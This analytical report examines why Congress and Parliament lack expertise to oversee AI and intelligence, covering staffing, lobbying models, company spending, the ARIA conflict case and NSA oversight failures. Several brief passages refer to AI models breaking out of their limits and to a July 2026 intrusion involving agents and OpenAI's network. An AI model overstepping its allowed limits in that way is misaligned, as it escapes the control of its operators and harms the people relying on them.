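**Technical knowledge wins few votes.** If so, offices are likely to spend money on publicity before expertise. There is some sign of this in House committee pay. The median communications director earned $178,736 in 2025, about $49,000 more than the median professional staff member. Since 2011, pay for communications directors has risen by 18 per cent in real terms, while pay for professional staff members has fallen by 2.5 per cent. The comparison is rough, because it covers only 15 communications directors, and senior professional staff earned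 almost as much as the directors.

Polls show that most Americans want Congress to regulate AI, according to Here & Now. This demand has probably not changed the incentive, because voters can see whether a member has sponsored an AI bill far more easily than they can judge whether the bill would work.

**Voters think Congress has too many staff.** Kosar says this assumption leaves few politicians willing to argue for more. His claim fits the 1994 election, which the Republicans won after promising to cut House committee staff by a third. They then cut slightly more than that, and closed the Office of Technology Assessment in the same round of cuts.

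That explanation does not fit what happened next. The House had 9,267 staff in 1985 and 9,247 in 2023, so the total barely changed over the long run, but jobs moved from committees to other offices. Leadership offices nearly tripled in size, and the offices that run the House's administration, security and computers grew from 445 people to 1,190. Senators face the same voters, yet they rebuilt their committee staffs. Graves and Schuman suggest another motive for the House cuts: weaker committees gave party leaders more control, and the leaders probably intended that.

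**Each member of Congress has a reason to protect personal staff and let shared staff decline.** A member who hires an aide gets all of that aide's time. A member who votes for a larger support agency shares its work with 534 others, including opponents who can still attack the spending. This incentive exists even when shared experts would save the public much more than they cost.

The staffing record mostly follows this pattern. Between 1985 and 2023, House members' offices lost 1 per cent of their staff and House committees lost 41 per cent. Between 1994 and 2015, GAO shrank by about a third and the Congressional Research Service by about a quarter, while the Congressional Budget Office grew from 218 staff to 235. Members have a direct interest in keeping the Budget Office staffed because they need its cost estimates to get bills through, but they can pass a bill without technical advice.

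Even small funding requests for shared research have to compete for attention. In March 2026 the Library of Congress asked for an extra $5.4 million for an AI system, partly to help the Congressional Research Service analyse legislative data. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) quotes the acting Librarian's warning that without such a system "we will be left behind, as will Congress". OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more than the requested amount, $6 million, on lobbying in 2025.

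**Outside groups supply information free.** Companies offer briefings, and think tanks and trade associations offer papers and draft arguments, so an office can get by without paying for its own research. It is hard to say how much of the gap this causes. Graves and Schuman describe lobbyists and think tanks stepping in after the cuts of the 1990s, which suggests that they filled a shortage Congress had already created. If staff had found the free material an adequate replacement, more of them would have been satisfied in 2016. The material probably prolongs the shortage rather than causing it, because the office always has something to read before a vote.

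**Trained staff leave.** The lobbying figures support this, and each departure takes away knowledge that the office paid to build. Low pay is only part of the reason. Real pay for professional staff on House committees rose between 2016 and 2025, yet departures for lobbying jumped in 2025. Staff also have little time to learn. A trainer of congressional staff told AEI that many had fallen behind on AI because "their calendars are full". An office that raises an aide's salary without reducing the number of subjects and the amount of constituent mail the aide handles will gain little expertise.

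The shared-benefits explanation has the best support because it predicts both the overall shortage and which staff would disappear. It does not explain why the Senate's committees recovered. One possible reason is that each senator depends more on committee staff, because 100 senators have to cover the same subjects as 435 House members, but the staffing figures are not enough to test this.

### Are a few specialists enough?

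A few members of Congress know AI well. Don Beyer, a 76-year-old Democrat from Virginia, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the draft law on frontier AI, has a master's in artificial intelligence. Congress does not need all 535 members to have this expertise, because legislators have always relied on colleagues who know a subject better than they do.

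Two or three legislators with technical knowledge may be enough to write one bill. Oversight is harder to leave to them, because many committees conduct it at once. The Senate alone has 20 committees, and AI now comes up in the work of most of them. Representative Beyer's degree does little to help the Senate Armed Services Committee question the Pentagon about a targeting system.

Rank also matters, because committee chairs hold the power to call hearings and issue subpoenas, and some of them do not use AI. A technical degree does not give a member more access to a company's logs.

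Members may also discount what a colleague with a technical degree says if that colleague belongs to the other party. The Brennan Center argues that reliance on one-sided outside information makes it harder for the parties to agree on basic facts. Each party would need someone it trusts on every committee that deals with technology, and in practice most of those people would have to be staff. One specialist for each party on each of the 20 Senate committees would mean 40 people, or about 3 per cent of the staff those committees already have.

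## How does what firms know become influence over law?

Technology companies know things that legislators need to know, and they employ people to share that knowledge with them. Two theories explain how this becomes influence. In the first, lobbyists do free work for legislators who already agree with them, and this help matters most to offices short of staff and expertise. In the second, a company advises a legislator who has no access to the facts and so cannot check the advice.

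### Free work for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that neither buying votes nor changing minds explains what lobbyists do. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them and avoid their opponents. If companies are buying votes, the price is very low. One study the paper cites put it at $180 in extra campaign contributions during the 1985 farm bill and $130 in 1990. Think tanks with no campaign money also get plenty of meetings.

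They instead describe lobbying as a legislative subsidy, meaning free research, drafting and staff work for legislators who already share the lobbyist's aims. Legislators who want to change a policy have to write amendments, count votes and win over colleagues, but they care about many issues and never have enough staff. A lobbyist works on one or two issues, knows them better and has time to spare. The lobbyist's help therefore lets legislators do more without changing what they want.

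How a lobbyist's help on one issue affects an office's work on others depends on the form of the help. Suppose an aide has 40 hours and would spend 10 on AI and 30 on housing. If a lobbyist hands over a finished speech on AI, the aide saves a few hours and can spend most of them on housing. Hall and Deardorff call this a simple grant. They think a matching grant is the better comparison, because an office usually has to do some work itself to use the help. If the lobbyist offers to develop an amendment on AI with the aide, for example, the office may now spend 20 hours on AI and 20 on housing, in addition to the lobbyist's own hours on AI. Housing then gets less attention, even though nobody has changed their mind about it.

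Hall and Deardorff conclude that "representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised". A legislator who says that lobbyists just help the office do its job may be sincere. The arrangement is unfair because this help comes from those who can afford to provide it, and business groups pay for far more lobbying than anyone else.

On this theory, lobbyists have little reason to mislead the legislators they help, because both want the same result. They turn to persuasion mainly when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the outcome is in doubt. Later research found that lobbyists also approach undecided legislators, not only allies, so persuasion may be more common than the theory suggests.

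Hall and Miler (2008) extend the idea to oversight, arguing that lobbyists do part of the work when a sympathetic legislator challenges an agency. This adds to the fire-alarm model of oversight, because the group that raises the alarm can also supply the questions and background research. People who are harmed but have no lobbyist must find a legislator willing to do that work without help.

### Advice that a legislator cannot check

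Lobbyists and legislators often want slightly different things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an expert who knows the truth and advises a decision-maker who does not, when both know how their aims differ. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check any of it.

Suppose a legislator must decide how much freedom to leave AI companies, from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no rules). The company knows which level is best for the public, while the legislator considers every level equally likely to be best. The legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the best one. The company wants slightly more freedom than is best for the public, and the extra amount is its bias, b, set here at 0.05.

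Exact figures are useless to the legislator because the company would exaggerate them. If the legislator believed them, a company that knew the right answer was 0.40 would say 0.45. If the legislator expected this and subtracted 0.05, the company would say 0.50, and so on. Rough statements can still be credible, because exaggerating would mean moving up a whole category, which would give the company more freedom than it wants.

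The company can credibly report only which of N intervals contains the truth. N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. When b = 0.05, the expression equals 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4, so there are three intervals. Their widths increase by 0.2 and must add up to 1, so the boundaries between them are at 0.133 and 0.467.

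The legislator does best by choosing the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A company that knows the truth is 0.40 would like the legislator to choose 0.45. If it reports honestly, the legislator chooses 0.3, which is 0.15 too low for the company. If it claimed the top interval, the legislator would choose 0.733, which is 0.283 too high, so the company reports honestly.

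An interval of width w adds w³/12 to the expected squared error. With no advice there is one interval of width 1, and the error is 0.083. With the company's advice it falls to 0.016. The same formulas give these results for other levels of bias:

| Company's bias (b) | Intervals it can report | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

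These are the best cases. The model also allows less informative outcomes, including one in which the legislator ignores everything the company says.

In this model, the legislator's estimates are correct on average, because the legislator knows the company's bias and allows for it. The harm comes from the detail that the company's message leaves out. The bottom interval is the narrowest, so a legislator learns more when a company admits that it needs strict rules than when it claims to need few. The company is also worse off, with an expected loss of 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could prove the truth and the legislator acted on it. A company with a small bias may therefore gain from an outside inspector whom legislators trust.

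Suppose the legislature also has an honest office that can find out only whether the truth lies above or below 0.5. Alone, the office reduces the error to 0.021, so the biased company is the more useful adviser. But if the office announces its finding first, the company can then credibly report which of two intervals within that half contains the truth, one 0.15 long and the other 0.35. Together they reduce the error to 0.008, about half the error with the company's advice alone. A small technical staff can therefore be worth having even when it knows much less than the industry.

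That result assumes that the company hears what the office found. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, showed that an expert's advice can become less informative when the decision-maker keeps some knowledge private.

In the model, letting the company choose the rule works better than having legislators decide with any of the advice above, as long as the company's bias is small. At a bias of 0.05, the error would be b², or 0.0025. At a bias of 0.3, it would be 0.09, slightly worse than guessing. In practice, legislators do not know the bias in advance, and a company allowed to set its own rules would have a strong incentive to understate it.

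In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) survey later versions of the model in which experts lose something by lying, some experts are always honest, some listeners are naive, or the listener does not know the expert's bias. In another version, several rounds of conversation reveal more than a single report, but only with a kind of lottery that has no equivalent in committee hearings. The basic model assumes that the legislator understands the advice and has time to act on it, but Hall and Deardorff think legislators more often lack the capacity to use information than the information itself. The model's figures show how bias removes detail from advice, but they do not measure how wrong any real law is.

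The assumption that lying carries little penalty is perhaps the least realistic, since Hall and Deardorff note that a lie can ruin a lobbyist. But a lie damages a reputation only if someone discovers it, and nobody outside the FBI was able to catch even its wrong count of locked phones.

Together, the two theories suggest that undecided legislators get the vaguest advice and the least help from companies, even though their votes depend most on the facts. Companies can be most precise with legislators whose aims are close to theirs, and they also do the most work for them.

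### How much technology companies spend

Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists for six technology companies in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress (*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported 307 for the first quarter. Alphabet, which owns Google, alone paid for 111, about as many people as work in the Government Accountability Office's whole technology assessment team, though many outside lobbyists divide their time among several clients.

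Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. That is almost enough to pay a year's salary for one more legislative assistant for every member of Congress.

The six companies spend very different amounts. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). All the others come from two Issue One analyses, the 2026 one and *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*.

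| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Lobbying spending by specialist AI companies is growing fastest. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year before. POGO's totals for these companies are higher than Issue One's, so the two sets of figures can't be read as one series. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta still spent the most of any large technology company that quarter, at $5.9 million.

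These totals cover lobbying of both Congress and the executive branch, on every subject. Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety and privacy, among other issues. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. For AI alone, Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million in 2025.

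Lobbying spending is a poor guide to how much a company's knowledge counts, because a company can be the only source of a fact without employing any lobbyists. Meta spent five times as much as OpenAI in the second quarter, but the 29 House members who wanted to know how often AI models had broken out of their limits had to ask OpenAI.

### Paying to be heard

Lobbyists also use the word "access", but they mean a chance to speak to the people who decide. Paying for that chance is different from supplying information, though one often leads to the other. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives".

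Hall and Deardorff suspected that a campaign contribution may get a lobbyist's call returned, mostly by an allied legislator, and that the lobbyist then uses the call to offer help. They were writing about contributions from political action committees, which are funds that give money to candidates. The typical contribution was well under $1,000.

Technology companies and their leaders now give far more money, much of it to causes the president favours. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for a new White House ballroom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the president's political action committee. Such donations may help a company get a meeting, but they are unlikely to teach anyone how an AI model works.

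Firms can also use political connections to keep information from legislators. Issue One says the White House intervened to spare the heads of Meta and Alphabet from testifying at a Senate hearing planned for July 2026 on child safety and alleged misstatements to Congress. If that account is right, the two companies used their standing with the executive to avoid questions from the legislature.

Election spending can change who sits in Congress. Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund. The company wants Congress to regulate AI, and a rival fund with links to OpenAI has spent money on the other side. Some members of Congress suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. A company that asks for regulation can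 still be biased, so legislators should check its technical claims as carefully as those of a company that opposes regulation.

Limits on donations could make access to legislators fairer, but legislators would still need another way to learn what happened in a company's tests. Legislators may also request meetings themselves. In July 2026, for example, a House subcommittee wrote to OpenAI and requested a briefing. Company briefings, such as those on Anthropic's Mythos model, can be useful even though the company chooses what to show.

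### The revolving door

People who move between government and industry, a practice critics call the revolving door, take knowledge with them. The 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025 know how their old offices work, who makes the decisions and which arguments succeed. Hall and Deardorff class this knowledge as political intelligence and count it among the main things lobbyists provide. When an employee leaves the legislature to lobby for a company, the knowledge gap can widen because the legislature loses expertise and the company learns more about the legislature.

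A British case from September 2026 shows how hard it is to police such moves. Matt Clifford had advised the prime minister on AI, written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and become the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September the public learned that he was joining Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair.

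Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal from certain decisions. She also asked what the OpenAI incident meant for British AI safety rules.

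Clifford decided on 6 September to resign as chair, saying the new job should not distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced the decision, and Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, thought the facts fitted either Clifford's account or the newspaper's. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that Onwurah called the resignation right but said that "important questions remain". A second committee, Business and Trade, asked the government in a letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), to publish its assessment and say whether it would review the rules on such moves. The committee also complained that the department had not told it directly about the resignation.

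In reply, the science minister revealed that officials had known of the planned move since 31 July, 33 days before the public did (McDonald, 2026). In August they had agreed safeguards, including Clifford's withdrawal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford would stay until 6 November under tighter limits, which ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic. The minister also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process, but did not say in the letter what kind of conflict would be too serious to manage.

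Both committees were concerned that outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards worked, because a person cannot forget what they know about a government's plans. Neither accused Clifford of passing anything on. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) objected that British start-ups would now compete against a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to champion them.

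MPs didn't need technical expertise to question this appointment. They had heard evidence from Clifford as ARIA's chair a year earlier, but they lacked a piece of information that the department had. They got answers within about two weeks of the appointment becoming public.

Banning such moves would deter some specialists from joining Britain's AI Security Institute, because they could never go back to industry. Industry-linked fellowships, which bring specialists into public offices temporarily, involve a similar compromise. A waiting period between jobs would let some political intelligence go out of date while leaving people's technical skills mostly intact. Earlier disclosure would have even fewer drawbacks. If the department had told the committees in August, MPs could have challenged the arrangement before it began.

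### When rival lobbies correct one another

Lobbyists often tell legislators true and useful things that nobody else would have told them. Defenders of lobbying add that when one group misleads, a rival has an interest in exposing it. Some of the best evidence comes from American bills to suspend tariffs on particular imports. In *Protection for Free?*, Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) studied such bills from 1999 to 2006 and found that objections from domestic producers of competing goods made Congress less likely to grant a suspension, even allowing for what each side spent on lobbying.

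Tariffs are an easy case because each bill concerns a particular product, and the firms that make it know at once that they stand to lose. They also know whether they can supply the product themselves, which is much of what Congress needs to find out.

Copyright is a similar case in technology policy. In Australia in 2026, Anthropic proposed that publishers who did not want AI companies to use their work should opt out. One way to do this is robots.txt, a website file that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone. The broadcaster SBS replied that such mechanisms are "routinely ignored or bypassed", according to *ABC and SBS want AI firms to pay for news* (Stan, 2026). A legislator might not have known to ask about this, but a broadcaster can look for evidence of it in its own server records.

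Organised opponents can also win. *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beeban Kidron and Ed Newton-Rex helped stop a British plan for a copyright opt-out, then warned Australia against a similar one. Unlike people turned down for a job by a hidden scoring system, the creative industries they were defending already had well-known members and a clear financial stake.

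Rivalry also fails to inform legislators when competitors want the same thing. AI companies compete for customers, but they may all prefer weak disclosure rules, and then none has much reason to correct another's account of what such rules would cost. Of the 324 lobbyists Issue One counted, 31 worked for two or more of the six companies. Legislators can learn from AI companies' disagreements over regulation, but a dispute between two companies may leave out what both would rather not discuss.

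Even opposed lobbies may never confront each other. Hall and Deardorff predict that each side will visit its own allies, so two legislators may hear opposite stories and neither will hear a rebuttal. A public hearing easily solves this problem, provided the chair invites both sides to testify together and someone on the committee can follow the argument.

Legislators can learn more when companies can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Crawford-Sobel approach with an older one in which firms can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose five AI companies have had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents, and each can prove its number. The company with none publishes its record. Legislators then assume that the silent companies average 2.5 incidents, so the companies with one and two publish as well. That raises the average for the silent companies to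 3.5, so the company with three publishes too. Only the company with four stays silent, and legislators can infer that it has the worst record.

The argument works only if legislators know that the company has the figure it is withholding and can see no innocent reason for its silence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic told the House members how often its models had overstepped their limits. A sceptical legislator could assume the worst, but a company might also stay quiet because its lawyers are cautious or because it has never counted the incidents.

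A rival can expose a false claim only if it has evidence of its own, as Hugging Face had after the July 2026 intrusion. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, its competitors would have known no more than Congress did.

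## Why can parliaments seldom check what security services tell them?

Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators rely on outsiders to alert them to problems, hardly works for intelligence services because most people who know about the services' work are not free to speak. Legislators therefore depend on what the services tell them. The United States and Britain have set up special committees whose members may see secret material, but these members often have no expert help in judging what they hear and nothing to compare it with.

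### How Congress learns of a secret programme

Until the 1970s Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves. Then the press reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Both chambers investigated and created permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*.

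Suppose an agency wants to build a secret system for analysing intercepted messages. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the president to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. If only a short list of people may know about the system, it is a controlled access programme. The head of the agency must then notify the relevant committees and the leaders of Congress before setting it up or spending money on it, but does not need the committees' approval.

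The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* qualifies this duty by requiring agencies to inform the committees only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Agencies may not use the law to withhold information on the grounds that telling the committees would be an unauthorised leak. But they still have some discretion over how much detail to give, and a committee can't object to an omission it doesn't know about.

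Sometimes only a few members hear about a programme. In extraordinary circumstances, the US president can limit notice of a covert action (a secret operation to influence events abroad) to eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. In an emergency, the president can tell Congress afterwards, "in a timely fashion".

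Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, but their staff do. Amy Zegart reported in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011) that few aides in members' personal offices had clearances, nearly all of them too low for much of the intelligence committees' work. The Senate already paid for a designated staff member for each senator on its intelligence committee, and in 2021 it began to let every senator have one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive material. Members must read classified documents in a secure room, and one committee aide told Zegart that fewer than half of them did.

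A member who doubts an agency's technical claim cannot just ask a computer science professor about it, because the professor has no clearance. The committee can have an expert cleared, but the executive runs the background checks. This approach worked in the late 1990s, when the Senate committee brought in a group of cleared scientists and engineers to study whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was keeping up with technology.

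A member who remains suspicious also needs the chair's support, as on other committees. Under the House committee's rules (*Publication of Committee Rules*, Congressional Record, 2025), the chair can stop an investigation already under way, and all briefings are closed to the public.

### The agencies' reasons

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to limit who sees their secrets. Someone who learns how an agency reads their messages can switch to another method the same day, and an informant whose name leaks may be killed. Foreign services may stop sharing intelligence if they cannot trust the recipient to protect it. Britain does not even publish the separate budgets of its three main agencies, because an adversary could use them to work out where the agencies concentrate their efforts.

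Each additional person who knows a secret adds some risk that it will leak, and politicians have more reasons than most people to talk. Agencies are therefore right to resist telling all 535 members of Congress how an operation works. The risk is a weaker reason for refusing to tell a few cleared overseers, who rarely need an informant's name to judge whether a programme is legal or effective.

Oversight can also help the agencies. The heads of Britain's intelligence bodies often tell their oversight committee that its scrutiny gives them a "licence to operate". An agency can answer public suspicion better by showing that independent people have examined its work than by only asking for trust.

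### The telephone records

The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records shows how several of these restrictions can combine. From October 2001 the agency collected records of Americans' phone calls, including the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what people said. Analysts used the records to look for unknown contacts of suspected terrorists.

At first the programme relied on the president's authority alone, and the White House told only a few members of Congress about it. One was Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. After a briefing in July 2003 on the wider surveillance programme that included the phone records, Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand and kept a sealed copy of the letter. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the activities, let alone endorse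 them. The committee had lawyers, but the limits on access prevented him from consulting them or other staff.

In 2006 the government placed the NSA's phone records programme under the supervision of a secret court, using a section of the Patriot Act that lets investigators obtain business records. The court told the NSA to search the database only for numbers with a reasonable, documented link to terrorism. In January 2009 government lawyers reported that the agency had been comparing incoming records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. The NSA explained that no single person at the agency had fully understood the system's technical workings. For nearly three years it had given the judges a wrong description of its own system. A legislative committee that asked how the system worked might have been given the same description.

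Most members of Congress still had to vote on the law. When the relevant section came up for renewal in 2011, the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a classified paper describing the programme and asked them to let all members read it. The Senate committee did so, but the House committee did not pass on the invitation, though it said members could attend briefings. Dozens of representatives who had taken office that January voted without a chance to read the paper.

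Some senators knew what the programme did but could not say so. At a public hearing in March 2013, Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question the day before and knew the answer was wrong, but correcting it in public would have revealed classified information. Three months later the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked the court order, and Clapper apologised for his answer, calling it "clearly erroneous".

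The NSA's director then defended the programme by saying that surveillance had helped to disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots, a figure that combined results from the phone records and a separate programme aimed at foreigners. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small independent federal agency, reviewed the individual cases. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

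With only five members and a small staff, the board reached this finding in about half a year. It needed access to the case files and the patience to ask what would have happened in each case without the phone records. The intelligence committees could have asked the same question at any time after 2006. It is hard to say how much a lack of staff and a lack of interest each contributed to their failure to do so, since several of their leaders supported the programme before and after the leak.

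### Zegart's study of the committees

Before the Snowden leak, most critics blamed weak oversight on the secrecy of President George W. Bush's administration. Zegart, a political scientist, accepted that secrecy mattered but argued that Congress had also weakened itself. She interviewed more than eighty current and former intelligence officials, legislators and congressional staff, and nearly all thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

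She also counted the hearings that fifteen House and Senate committees held in five of the years from 1985 to 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in all but one of those years. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs held 104.

Hearing counts are a rough measure of oversight. An intelligence committee can also learn a great deal from briefings and phone calls that nobody counts, and Zegart points out that officials may drop a bad idea because they expect a hearing. Her comparison of bills is even weaker evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year and the Commerce Committee 241, but the Commerce Committee covers far more subjects.

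Her evidence that members lack intelligence experience is stronger. Of the 535 members of Congress who took office in 2009, only two had worked in an intelligence agency. By contrast, a third or more of the members of the armed services committees typically had military experience. Bob Graham, who once chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that learning the basics took half of a member's eight-year term.

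That limit was a rule Congress had made for itself. Most committees let members stay as long as they like, but the House limited service on its intelligence committee to four two-year terms, and the Senate had a similar limit for almost thirty years. The share of members who served for at least ten years was correspondingly low:

| Members serving ten years or more, 1975–2008 | Intelligence | Armed Services | Banking |
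|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 15% | 30% | 31% |
| House | 5% | 32% | 23% |

The usual justification for the term limits was that long-serving members would grow too close to the agencies. Zegart doubted this, because Congress had not applied the same reasoning to the armed services committees. She thought the limits survived because they suited members' interest in re-election. A senator from Iowa who learns about farming can expect votes and campaign help in return. Intelligence has no comparable constituency, and members can't tell voters what they have done. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said that "no member ever gets a bridge built" by serving on the committee. A term limit lets members move on to work that is more useful to their careers.

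The electoral incentive probably explains why few members seek the work. It explains the limits on how long they can serve less convincingly, because members who want to leave a committee can usually ask for another one, so a limit mostly removes people who would have stayed. The Senate also abolished its limit in a 2004 reform, although senators want to be re-elected as much as representatives do.

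Congress had other ways to make up for inexperienced members but made little use of them. The Senate committee's staff fell from 40 in 1977 to 34 in 2007, while the Armed Services Committee's staff grew by 59 per cent. About a thousand employees of the Government Accountability Office held top secret clearances, but the office stayed out of the CIA and many other agencies for more than forty years because the agencies and the Justice Department insisted on it.

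Even when a committee knew enough to object to a programme, it could not always stop it. The intelligence committees authorise programmes, but the appropriations committees provide the money. In 2004 Rockefeller revealed on the Senate floor that the Intelligence Committee had twice voted, with support from both parties, to kill a classified satellite programme. The New York Times reported that its cost had grown from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that it could take pictures only in daylight and clear weather. The appropriators kept paying for it. They had little time to examine it, since each professional staff member on the Senate subcommittee for defence spending was responsible for about $91 billion a year.

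Zegart doubted that oversight would improve much even if the executive told Congress everything at once, because a briefing's usefulness depends on the questions members ask. The telephone case partly supports her, since better questions could have tested the claims about foiled plots. But Rockefeller's problem in 2003 was that nobody who could have helped him was allowed in the room.

### What has changed since 2011

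A few more members now arrive with relevant experience. Will Hurd, Abigail Spanberger and Elissa Slotkin, for example, all worked for the CIA before entering the House, and Slotkin is now a senator. The House committee also has a subcommittee for the NSA and cyber operations. Congress has made some funding conditional on being informed, as in the rules on controlled access programmes, which gives agencies a practical reason to inform it on time.

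The House still has its term limit. The Washington Times (2025) described the rule as a maximum of four Congresses in any six, with an exception for the chair. When Speaker Mike Johnson decided not to reappoint Mike Turner as chair in January 2025, Turner had already used up the time allowed to an ordinary member, so he had to leave the committee. The House lost an experienced overseer, and future chairs learned how much their place depends on the Speaker.

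The Government Accountability Office gained slightly more access in 2011, when a directive required intelligence agencies to generally cooperate with its auditors. But the agencies could still withhold information on the core intelligence matters that the two congressional intelligence committees oversee.

### The British committee and its landlord

In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (ISC) does this work. It oversees the domestic service MI5, the foreign service MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and parts of three government departments. It has nine members from both houses. The prime minister nominates them, Parliament appoints them and they elect their own chair. Before the committee can publish a report, the prime minister has to consider whether anything in it would harm the agencies' work.

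In 2013 Parliament gave the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) a wider remit, and the government agreed that it should have 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million a year. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had cut this to 9 posts and £1.425 million, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). The bodies it oversees were by then spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. Homeland Security Group, the Home Office's security arm, had grown from just over 500 staff to 1,229. The committee's budget was about £1 for every £3,000 that the main intelligence account had spent in 2022/23.

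The committee said that these shortages and its outdated remit had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. It also needed specialists to keep up with new technology but had too few posts to bring them in.

The staff of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee worked for the Cabinet Office, which also houses two of the bodies the committee oversees. Ministers accepted in 2013 that this arrangement was untenable and promised safeguards. The committee says that officials later ignored those promises completely and that its staff came under "exceptional pressure". In March 2024 its members voted unanimously for an independent office linked to Parliament, which would probably require a change in the law.

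The committee cannot oversee some security work at all. A memorandum agreed with the prime minister in 2013 lists the bodies it may oversee, and governments have hardly updated the memorandum since, while moving security work into other departments. The Investment Security Unit, for instance, advises on whether foreign takeovers threaten national security. It is now in the Cabinet Office, but the Business and Trade Committee scrutinises it, and that committee cannot routinely handle classified material. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is not on the list either.

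Even so, the ISC has shown that a committee with access can get legislation changed. In 2023 the government proposed to let more public authorities demand communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and where. The ISC asked which authorities, a question that required no knowledge of telecommunications engineering, and the government could not give a complete list. After several interventions by ISC members, ministers amended the bill to name them.

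Facts about operations are harder to check than the wording of a bill. The committee can generally examine an operation only once it has ended, and ministers can withhold some sensitive information. It also works slowly, partly because of government delays. In May 2021 it began an inquiry into the agencies' use of cloud technologies (computing services run in remote data centres). In a written statement as prime minister, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, Starmer (2026) told Parliament that he had received the report in January 2026 and replied in March. Both the report and the reply are secret, so other MPs do not know what the committee's nine members concluded after more than four years of work.

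The committee's relations with the government began to improve in 2025. In July it met the prime minister for the first time in over ten years, and the government granted its request for 15 posts beyond the original 15.1. By December the committee was recruiting, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), which still gave a Cabinet Office email address for the committee's press officer.

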